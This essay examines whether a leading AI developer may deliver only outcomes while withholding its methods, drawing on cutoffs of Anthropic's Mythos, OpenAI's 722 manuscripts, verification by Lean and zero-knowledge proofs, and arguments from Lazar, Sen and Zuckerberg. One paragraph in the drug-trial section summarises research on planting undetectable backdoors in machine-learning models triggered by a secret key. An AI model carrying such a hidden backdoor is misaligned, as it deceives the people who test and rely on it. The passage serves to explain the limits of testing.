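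The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had the longest publicly known wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic offered it access in late May, and one point of dispute was how much of European systems the company could see while the agency used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. An unnamed source said that the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested the original Mythos, had not received Mythos 5.1 either.

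This comes close to Pettit's description. The interruption lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the direct damage was probably small. But foreign users had no vote on the order and no obvious way to appeal it. Anthropic's goodwill was also of limited use to them, because its government made the decision. The case is weaker evidence about finished outcomes, because a foreign company that had already used Mythos to repair its software kept the repairs, though it could not get new ones.

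### How recipients respond

Many Europeans concluded that they needed their own AI. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, the mathematician Gitta Kutyniok calls for an "Airbus moment", a joint investment in models, chips and computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos and should secure access by contract, backed by investment in data centres and credible trade threats. Sevenard and Cook (2026) note in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* that the European Commission, in its action plan of 7 July, concedes that frontier AI comes mostly from outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who can use it.

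BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reports that Canada has taken a stake in the Toronto AI company Cohere, joined Europe's supercomputing network and begun an $890 million programme to build a public AI supercomputer. Cohere's co-founder, Aidan Gomez, had called the June U.S. order "a massive wake-up call" in The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, although his company stood to gain if governments heeded the warning.

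Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that countries without frontier AI will by default get its disruption and few of its benefits. He expects the gap to widen because leading companies can use their best models to build the next ones, reinvest the revenue and restrict what others see. Even if Europeans became richer in absolute terms, they might eventually be unable to refuse American demands for land or military bases.

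Leicht concedes that a few months' lead in research may not matter much while a new product takes two years to manufacture. It would matter more if factories worked faster and manufacturers learned from each product how to improve the next. For now, he recommends that middle powers (rich or sizeable countries that cannot match the United States or China) make themselves hard to replace. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, and other countries have factories and hospitals that can make and test what an AI invents. Middle powers could also host data centres for American companies in exchange for equal access to models. Those companies would then have a reason to lobby Washington on behalf of their hosts.

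An outcomes-only supplier would deliberately remove some of the recipients' leverage by running the trials and factories itself. The better it protected its knowledge in this way, the less it would need the recipients.

Leicht's fallback is for allied countries to build a frontier model together. He estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and require about three million of Nvidia's advanced chips. He admits these are educated guesses, and he doubts the project will happen. It would have no obvious commercial return, and the United States could withhold the chips or the AI coding tools the engineers would want.

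### Could withholding create the rivals?

If dependence pushes recipients to build their own systems, a policy meant to protect the lead could end up shortening it. The catch-up model from the previous section, where k is the follower's gain from leakage, can include this. Let r be the extra pace the follower gains from money, engineers and customers that recipients send its way because they fear depending on the leader. It then draws level after

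12 / (k + r) months.

Without any such reaction, cutting k from 0.5 to 0.1 increased the time the follower needs from 24 months to 120. If the cut leads to an r of 0.2, the follower needs only 40 months, so withholding still helps the leader. At an r of 0.4 the follower needs 24 months again, and above that the leader would have done better to share. These values of r are only illustrations, because nobody has measured it.

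The histories suggest that r can be large but arrives slowly. Ariane took six years from approval to its first flight, Galileo took about 14 to its first services, and Afrigen was not ready in time for the pandemic it was meant to address. A leading developer that wants only a few years to test its systems safely might finish before any new project caught up, but one that planned to withhold its knowledge for decades should expect others to catch up.

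Dependence on one supplier would help a rival sooner if that rival already existed, because customers could switch to it without first learning to make the product themselves. When the Americans stopped supplying fuel for Tarapur, India could buy it from France and did not have to master enrichment. Countries that worry about American AI can already turn to China, which offers cheaper and more open systems. A leading supplier that frightens customers away may therefore strengthen the rival it fears most.

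Sharing knowledge might not have prevented the rivals. Japan built the H-II after years of receiving American technology, and China had military reasons to want its own navigation system regardless of the terms a supplier offered. In several cases, recipients seem to have built rivals because the supplier imposed a condition they found humiliating or dangerous, such as a ban on commercial use. A supplier can often drop such a condition without sharing any knowledge.

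### Recipients who stayed content

Most recipients never build their own alternative to the supplier. Dozens of countries rely on foreign satellites to navigate their ships and aircraft, and most of the roughly 30 countries with nuclear power buy their enriched uranium. Many of them could not afford an alternative, so their continued reliance doesn't prove that they are satisfied. Countries that had a real choice tell us more about whether recipients accept this dependence.

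The United Arab Emirates promised the United States in 2009 that it would not enrich uranium, forgoing that knowledge although it had plenty of money to pursue it. It then avoided depending on one supplier by signing fuel contracts with six companies from several countries. Its agreement with the United States also lets it ask for new terms if the United States gives one of the UAE's neighbours a better deal.

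Britain and France made opposite choices about nuclear missiles. In December 1962, President Kennedy agreed to sell Britain the submarine-launched Polaris and offered France similar terms, though the offer was less useful to France, which did not yet have warheads or submarines suited to Polaris. Britain accepted, and still draws its missiles from a stock in the United States. De Gaulle refused, and France built its own. Britain trusted the Americans more, but it also kept control of what it cared about most. It builds its own warheads and submarines and can fire the missiles without American permission.

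After leaving the EU, Britain lost its place in the secure service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. It considered building its own system but dropped the plan in 2020, when cost estimates ran into billions of pounds. By then it could combine free signals from several systems and had access to the American military signal.

Companies seem to mind dependence less than governments do. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, the researcher Francesca Musiani says most European businesses still put productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty, even though some had just lost access to the best models. A firm can usually switch to the second-best model and carry on, but a government also has to think about wars and epidemics, when switching may be impossible.

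### Guarantees and stockpiles

The simplest remedy is a promise to keep supplying. This helps recipients plan, but it reduces domination only if someone other than the supplier can enforce it. The United States had promised India 30 years of fuel, and neither that agreement nor Anthropic's arrangements with its customers survived a change of policy in Washington. A company's guarantee gives little protection if its government can cancel it, so recipients would want the government to sign too, and even then they might doubt that a later government would keep the promise.

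Once a country has filled a stockpile, it can draw on it without relying on the supplier's good faith. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, importing countries set up the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. The protection depends on how long the stock lasts compared with how long a replacement takes. If a country has S months of malaria pills and would need R months to make or buy another drug, it is exposed for R − S months. If it had three years of pills and could copy the drug in two, the supplier's threat to cut off supply would have little force.

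The supplier could let countries stockpile its products with little risk to its secrets, since someone studying a warehouse of pills would learn no more than from one box. But stockpiling only works for goods that can be stored. Surgery can't be, and last year's security patches don't fix flaws found this year. Countries with stockpiles would still fall behind if the supplier kept improving its products and stopped selling them the new versions.

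### Several suppliers and shared ownership

A second supplier limits how much harm the leading supplier can threaten. If the leader's product is worth V₁ to a recipient and the next best is worth V₂, the recipient loses only V₁ − V₂ if the leader cuts it off. The leader has the most power where its product has no substitute, as with a cure for a disease that nothing else treats. A recipient can insure itself against being cut off by paying to keep a slightly worse supplier in business.

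The leader, or its government, may not allow this. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, and a rival Chinese organisation within three weeks. "Everyone is hedging," says Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat. But the US State Department says that members of Pax Silica cannot also substantively support a competing vision, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*.

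Recipients can get a similar effect by making the supplier depend on them. Open Canada's *Canada Can Become Critical to the World* defines sovereignty as "freedom from coercion" rather than self-sufficiency, and recommends achieving it by owning something other countries would hate to lose. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Dada proposes that middle powers pool such assets, because technological progress can make any single one redundant. She also proposes raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing from 5% to 20% within five years, partly by offering data centre sites in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models.

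Shared ownership can give recipients a say in supply without giving them the knowledge behind it. France has enriched uranium since 2011 with centrifuges from a company it half owns, under a treaty that keeps the machines' design from the French side. Foreign governments that buy shares in a Russian enrichment centre at Angarsk get a claim on uranium but no access to the technology. A leading AI developer could likewise let recipient countries vote on who receives malaria pills first and when shipments may stop, while keeping the AI to itself.

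Votes of this kind answer Pettit's objection more directly than a promise does, because the supplier would no longer decide alone. But they require the supplier to share power, which one that provides only outcomes may not want to do. They also matter only if the supplier obeys them, and recipients may be unable to enforce that. Iran, for example, owned part of Eurodif, but the uranium enrichment plant was in France.

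### Releasing the knowledge if supply fails

Software buyers sometimes ask a vendor to leave its source code with an escrow agent, a neutral third party who hands it over if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. A malaria drug supplier could deposit its manufacturing instructions in the same way, to be released if shipments stopped for, say, 90 days. The supplier would then have a reason not to abuse its position, because it would lose its secret if it did. The deposit could cover only that one drug, not the AI that discovered it.

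However, the deposited instructions might not work. The laser builders Collins studied failed when they had only written sources, and a recipient with no trained chemists would have the same trouble in the middle of an epidemic. An independent team could test the deposit by making a batch, but then that team would know the process. The supplier would also worry about theft and about recipients provoking a dispute to trigger the release.

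Somebody would also have to decide that supply had failed before the escrow agent could release the secret. If the agent is in the supplier's country, a government that stops the shipments can forbid the release too. Putting the agent abroad would avoid this, but the supplier would have to export the secret before any crisis began, and its government could refuse permission.

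## Judging and accepting benefits whose methods are withheld

A guaranteed supply of malaria pills is worth little if the pills slowly damage the liver and nobody finds out. A recipient who never learns how the supplier made something has to judge it in other ways, and how well that works depends on the benefit. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof completely. Doctors can learn a lot about a drug by testing it, but never everything about it. With some services, the buyer may never learn whether the work was good.

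### Proofs that a machine can check

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small part of Lean, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or something already proved. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it, so a sceptical recipient could confirm a result that the supplier reached by a secret method.

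However, the kernel only checks the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes are two apart, like 11 and 13. A correct formal version would be "for every whole number N there is a p such that p > N, and p and p + 2 are both prime." The author might instead write "for every N there is a p such that *if* p > N, then p and p + 2 are both prime." Choosing p = 0 makes this true, because 0 is never greater than N and so the condition never applies. Lean would accept a very short proof of this statement, but the twin prime conjecture would remain unproven.

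A formal proof can also skip a step or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. Lean can list the axioms and gaps that a proof relies on, so a careful user should catch both. Only someone who understands the problem can check that the statement being proved is the right one, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

A supplier could even keep the proof itself secret. In the 1980s cryptographers invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose a supplier claims to have coloured a network of dots with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. It shuffles the three colours at random, seals each dot's colour in a digital envelope and lets the recipient pick one line. It then opens the two envelopes at the ends of that line. The recipient sees two different colours, but the shuffle makes the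 particular colours meaningless. The supplier reshuffles and they repeat the test. If the colouring breaks the rule anywhere among E lines, a randomly chosen line exposes the fault with a probability of at least 1/E, so the chance of cheating through k rounds is at most

(1 − 1/E)^k.

With 100 lines and 1,000 rounds, that is about one in 23,000.

Mathematicians can translate any claim that has a quickly checkable proof into a colouring problem of this kind. *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) uses a more efficient technique to build a zero-knowledge system for Lean. Within four and a half minutes per theorem, the system handled about 58% of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14% of those in its main mathematical library, so it probably can't handle a long research proof. If such systems improve, a supplier could show that a conjecture is true without revealing anything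 about why.

### What a drug trial can miss

Nobody can prove that a drug is safe in this way, because no set of axioms describes the human body. Researchers instead compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, which works even if nobody knows how the drug acts. The main limit is the number of patients. If none of the n patients who take a drug has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A malaria drug that seriously harmed none of the 3,000 people who took it in a trial might therefore still seriously harm one patient in 1,000, or 250,000 people a year if 250 million took it annually.

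British regulators approved the malaria drug Lapdap in 2003. GlaxoSmithKline withdrew it in 2008, after trials of a combination containing the same ingredients found dangerous anaemia in patients with an inherited enzyme deficiency that is common in malarial regions. Doctors already knew that one ingredient, dapsone, could have this effect, so they knew which patients to watch. A leading developer's AI might predict which patients a new drug would harm, and recipients would badly need that warning, though they could do without the reasoning behind it.

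Some defects come from the way a product is made. In 2018 companies recalled batches of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, because they contained a probable carcinogen. It had been forming since a Chinese manufacturer changed its process years earlier, and routine tests missed it because nobody was looking for it. European regulators knew about the change but did not foresee the problem, so even disclosing a method does not guarantee that regulators will catch its defects.

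Unlike a pill, software may work differently after a trial than it did during it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how a supplier could train a model to judge loan applications and hide a backdoor in it. Anyone with a secret key could then get an application approved by making tiny changes to it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical amount of outside testing would reveal the backdoor. A good test record is therefore much better evidence that software is free of accidental faults than that its supplier is honest.

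### Services that the buyer cannot judge

Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot easily judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether the appendix was diseased or healthy, and the surgeon who recommended the operation is also paid for it.

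Sellers seem to exploit this. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and more than a quarter of the dentists recommended treatment. Some of these recommendations may have been honest mistakes, but a patient could not have told which.

A malaria campaign would have the same problem. A supplier's team tests a feverish child, says she has malaria and gives her a pill, and four days later she is well. Many fevers go away by themselves, so her mother cannot know whether the pill cured the child or whether she had malaria at all. If the supplier earns a fee for each cure, it has a reason to diagnose malaria in children who don't have it.

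The remedy is for somebody else to recheck a sample. If a fraction f of the diagnoses are false and an independent laboratory retests n blood samples chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false diagnosis is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 5% of a supplier's malaria diagnoses are false, a laboratory that retests 60 of the blood samples has a 95% chance of catching at least one. It needs the blood and a reliable malaria test, but it doesn't need to know how the supplier's test works.

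Audits like this are impossible when no second test exists. If an AI advises a government to cut a tax and the economy grows, nobody can observe what would have happened without the cut. The government could only examine the reasons for the advice, which a supplier that delivers only outcomes would prefer to withhold.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results, many of them claimed solutions to open problems. Readers got the arguments but not the AI that produced them, so the release is an unusually good test of how well outsiders can judge such work.

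Fewer than half of the manuscripts appear to have machine-checked proofs. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says OpenAI claims to have formalised 300 of the main results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the share as about 42%, which matches 300 out of 722. OpenAI had been stricter with a smaller release in August. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that all ten results came with a formal proof, and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI calls the October manuscripts raw research data and warns that results without a formal proof may contain errors.

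Errors turned up within a day. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean has not checked.

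Mathematicians had read very few of the 722 manuscripts when three were withdrawn, so the withdrawals are weak evidence of a low error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought only seven were relevant and found only one with a formal proof. Some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. A colleague of Lee's told her that if he had received one as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin." Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, although Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

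Formal proofs do not remove all these doubts. Lee points out that AI-written formalisations have gone wrong before, including one for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids that OpenAI claimed to have solved in September. When she asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent October results, it called the result "a serious hallucination." The result could still be correct, because a weaker model may have failed to follow a stronger one's argument. A recipient who relies on a weaker AI to check a stronger one will often be unable to tell whether the argument is wrong or the checker failed to follow it.

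Even if all the proofs are correct, readers have to trust OpenAI's account of how the model found them. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that AI companies disclose the model, prompts and computing used for each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The table shows how much of this information OpenAI gave.

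| Information | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | Nothing |
| Prompts | Nothing |
| Computing used | An average, equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 in total, without a list of the failures |
| The model's reasoning | Summaries for 10 groups of results |

OpenAI says nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. A list of failures would not affect whether any particular proof is correct, but it would help outsiders judge how capable the model is, which a supplier protecting its lead might not want.

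### What mathematicians lose without the route

Many mathematicians are less worried about errors than about receiving correct answers without the understanding that used to come with them. In September, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for gaining insight, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long but contains little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide. In Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, compares receiving such results to being airdropped onto the summit of Everest.

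Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example of what people learn from attempting a problem themselves. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on. Starting from 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, this gives 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, then 6 and 6. He discovered that repeating this process with *n*th powers always leads to a constant, 1 × 2 × … × n. He did not prove the theorem, but he found a general rule that he wasn't looking for. If someone had given him a finished proof, he would have learned that the theorem was true but had no reason to play with cubes.

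Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto fears that this loss could become permanent. He sees a chance that human expertise in mathematics will be "totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Nobody could then tell whether a formal statement meant what its author claimed, and recipients would lose their best means of checking.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks these objections will look weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he replies that mathematicians already accept arguments too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages and took decades. He expects groups of mathematicians to study AI proofs and work out what they mean. This seems plausible for the October manuscripts, because the arguments are public and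 OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on them. Mathematicians could not do this if a supplier released only zero-knowledge proofs.

### When does a supplier owe an explanation?

Recipients might have a claim to an explanation even if they could check everything they received. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that good results alone do not justify power. Those who hold it must also follow fair procedures and have the authority to use it. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether these standards are met. They cannot do that if decisions are secret or come from a computer system that nobody can explain, so the powerful owe them an explanation.

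Lazar thinks people owe this explanation to the whole community as well as to the person a decision affects. If a clinic turns a man away, he may learn why, but his case cannot show him whether the clinic applies the same rule to his neighbours.

A supplier could reply that it is giving help and has no power over anyone. That may be true of a single shipment of pills, but it is much less convincing when a country depends on the supplier or when the supplier's AI decides which villages get treated first.

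Even then, Lazar's argument requires the supplier to explain the decision about who gets the drug, including the rule behind it and who chose that rule, but not how the drug was invented. The supplier could publish all of this without revealing how to make the drug. Explaining the decision is harder when an AI makes it. A low score alone doesn't explain to a village why it was refused, and a better explanation might reveal something about how the AI weighs evidence. A supplier that wanted to protect its AI could use a simple published rule instead, even if the AI would have made slightly better decisions.

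It is also unclear who belongs to the community when the supplier is American and the villages are in Malawi. If the community includes only Americans, the villagers get no explanation, even though they are the people most affected.

### The right to science

International law gives people a claim to science as well as to its products. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) recognises everyone's right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits." Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966), a binding treaty, recognises a right to enjoy "the benefits of scientific progress and its applications." A supplier that provides only outcomes might claim that vaccines and cheap electricity are the benefits, and that it has delivered them.

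The UN committee that monitors the treaty rejected such a narrow reading in its General Comment 25 (2020). It counts material results such as vaccinations, fertilizers and technological instruments as benefits, and a malaria pill provides only this kind. It also counts scientific knowledge and information, and science's role in forming critical citizens who can take a full part in a democracy.

This does not give anyone a right to the leading developer's AI. The same articles protect the interests of authors in their own scientific work, and the treaty allows states to limit its rights by law for the general welfare if the limits are compatible with the nature of those rights. Keeping the recipe for a toxin secret would presumably qualify. The committee's comments are guidance rather than law, and the treaty binds states, not companies. The United States, home to several of the leading developers,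 signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it. The right to science therefore requires secrecy to be justified but does not forbid it, and a supplier that withheld everything forever would have great difficulty justifying that.

### Sen on well-being and agency

The economist Amartya Sen explains why knowledge might matter to people who already have everything they need. In *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), he distinguishes how well a person's life goes from her agency, or her ability to pursue the goals she values. In later work he compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both may be equally hungry, but only the person fasting could choose to eat, and measuring only their food would miss this difference.

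In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen objects to treating people as "passive recipients of the benefits of cunning development programs." An outcomes-only model could easily become such a program. Suppose two countries have cut malaria deaths by the same amount, one by running its own campaign and the other by relying on a supplier. The first could decide to target tuberculosis next year, but the second would have to ask its supplier to do it.

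However, Sen also counts survival and health as freedoms in themselves. A child who dies of malaria has no agency, and one who is often ill misses the schooling that would help her run her own life. If secrecy really did make it possible to save more children, that would count for a lot in Sen's view.

Agency also does not require everyone to know how to make everything. People who cannot build a bus are still free to decide where to go on one. Sen's argument seems to require that recipients have a real say in what the supplier works on, and enough education to use that say. A supplier could offer both while keeping its methods secret, but then it could not decide by itself what is good for people.

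### Meta's case for giving everyone the AI

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposes the opposite policy in *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026. He wants to give every person an extremely capable AI to direct as they choose. His main reason, which is close to Sen's, is that people disagree about what makes a good life, so no company or panel of experts should decide for them. He also thinks new ideas often come from outsiders, such as the Wright brothers in their bicycle shop, whom a central supplier would never have thought to help.

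Zuckerberg's argument about safety depends on a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he expects trials would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to computer security and business, and concludes that the most dangerous course is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, which is what a supplier of finished outcomes would do.

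The essay also serves Meta's interests. The company already has billions of users to whom it could offer free AI, and it plans to auction extra computing. It asks governments to loosen restrictions on training data and defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe." That principle would help any developer trying to catch up with the leaders. Meta would probably favour these policies even if the argument for them were weak, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

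The comparison with lawyers works because two lawyers in a courtroom can answer each other. A person with a capable AI could not counter a new virus as quickly, because making and distributing a vaccine takes months, even if designing it takes minutes. Zuckerberg concedes that history offers little guidance on biological risk. He recommends controlling dangerous materials instead of knowledge, and speeding up the approval of cures. That might be enough if the materials are hard to get. Otherwise, giving everyone the AI would help the attacker sooner than it helped the victims.

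He also makes exceptions to equal access. Governments would receive early versions of new models so that they could repair critical systems first, and they might also get to use advanced systems before anyone else. So Meta also accepts some temporary withholding, and the disagreement is partly about how long it should last and who should decide.

Giving people an AI would let them choose their own goals, but it might not help them understand the results. A woman whose AI agent designs a treatment for her illness may understand the treatment no better than if a supplier had sent her the pill. She could at least ask the agent to explain it, and ask a rival agent whether the explanation was true.

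### Medicines that patients do not understand

Defenders of withholding can point out that people already accept many things without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and it relieved patients' pain for decades before the pharmacologist John Vane and his colleagues worked out how in 1971.

Nobody was hiding the explanation in that case, though, and any chemist was free to look for it. Patients who take a drug today also rely on doctors and regulators who know more than they do. The comparison works for a supplier that withholds its methods only if someone independent has tested the product and can publish the results.

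Patients also have to consent, which they can do without understanding the chemistry, as long as they know the risks, the alternatives and how uncertain the evidence is. They must be able to refuse, too, so clinics have to keep stocking the older malaria drugs.

Some benefits affect everyone at once, so individuals cannot refuse them. Suppose the supplier offers to release mosquitoes with an altered gene that spreads through the wild population until the insects can no longer carry malaria. One family could not opt out, and neither could a neighbouring country. The decision would need a vote or some other public procedure that could block the release, because nobody could recall the mosquitoes afterwards.

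The mathematicians had no such power. OpenAI's advisory group asked AI companies "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models," according to *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* in the Hindustan Times. OpenAI, which had helped assemble the group, followed some of its other advice but declined this request, saying it needed to keep evaluating its models. No advisory group owns the open problems of mathematics, and many mathematicians were delighted with the results, but a student who had spent three years on one of those problems had no way to stop an AI company from solving it.

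### Inspectors who keep secrets

The public does not need to see a method if it can trust inspectors who have. Uranium enrichment shows that even the inspectors do not need to see everything. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge technology agreed with the IAEA on how it would inspect their plants. Its inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to check that nobody is making uranium for bombs. The operators can hide sensitive details of the machines, because inspectors can check what a plant produces without knowing how to build one.

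Inspectors of an outcomes-only supplier could test random batches of pills, examine patients to check a treatment campaign's records, and check that an AI followed the published rule for choosing villages. They would need the skill to recognise a problem, funding that the supplier cannot withdraw, the freedom to publish even unfavourable conclusions, and the authority to stop a delivery.

Current arrangements fall well short of this. OpenAI's advisory group has not endorsed the October results, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI's refusal of the group's request shows that the group could not make the company stop. Meta plans to have its board of directors approve the safety criteria for each model and check that releases meet them. No recipient of Meta's AI can appoint or remove board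 members, though Zuckerberg calls the board independent.

Inspection also leaks information, as the visit of foreign experts to Akkuyu showed. The supplier will want few inspectors with narrow access, while recipients will want several from different countries, including some they chose themselves. A compromise might let recipients pick the inspectors and the supplier decide what equipment they bring, as long as the inspectors can still carry out their tests.

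### Secrecy with an end date

A supplier could also admit that withholding its methods has a real downside and justify it as temporary. If a new AI can find flaws in every hospital's software, a few months of secrecy might give the hospitals time to fix them. This argument is stronger than a general claim that knowledge is dangerous, because the supplier identifies a specific danger and a way for it to end.

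The end date for secrecy has to be a real limit, and governments have often failed to make it one. Under an American law of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret for national security. In peacetime each order lasts one year unless the government renews it, and it has renewed so many that more than 5,000 are in force. An annual limit may do little to end secrecy if the people who want it can extend it without convincing anyone else.

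An independent body should therefore decide on extensions, and the knowledge should be released automatically unless the supplier convinces that body that the danger remains. Some knowledge, such as how to make a particular virus more contagious, might stay dangerous for decades, but much of the rest could probably be released fairly soon. Companies can be slow to publish their methods even when they don't claim any danger. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but the methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, according to Scientific American.

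A supplier may also want to keep a method secret mainly to protect its lead. This could be legitimate if a longer lead makes the world safer, but the supplier would have to say how it plans to use the time and let others check that it does so. Each secret also needs its own deadline, because an AI that keeps improving will keep creating new dangers. If one deadline covered everything, a supplier could cite the latest danger to keep withholding a malaria drug it discovered ten years earlier.
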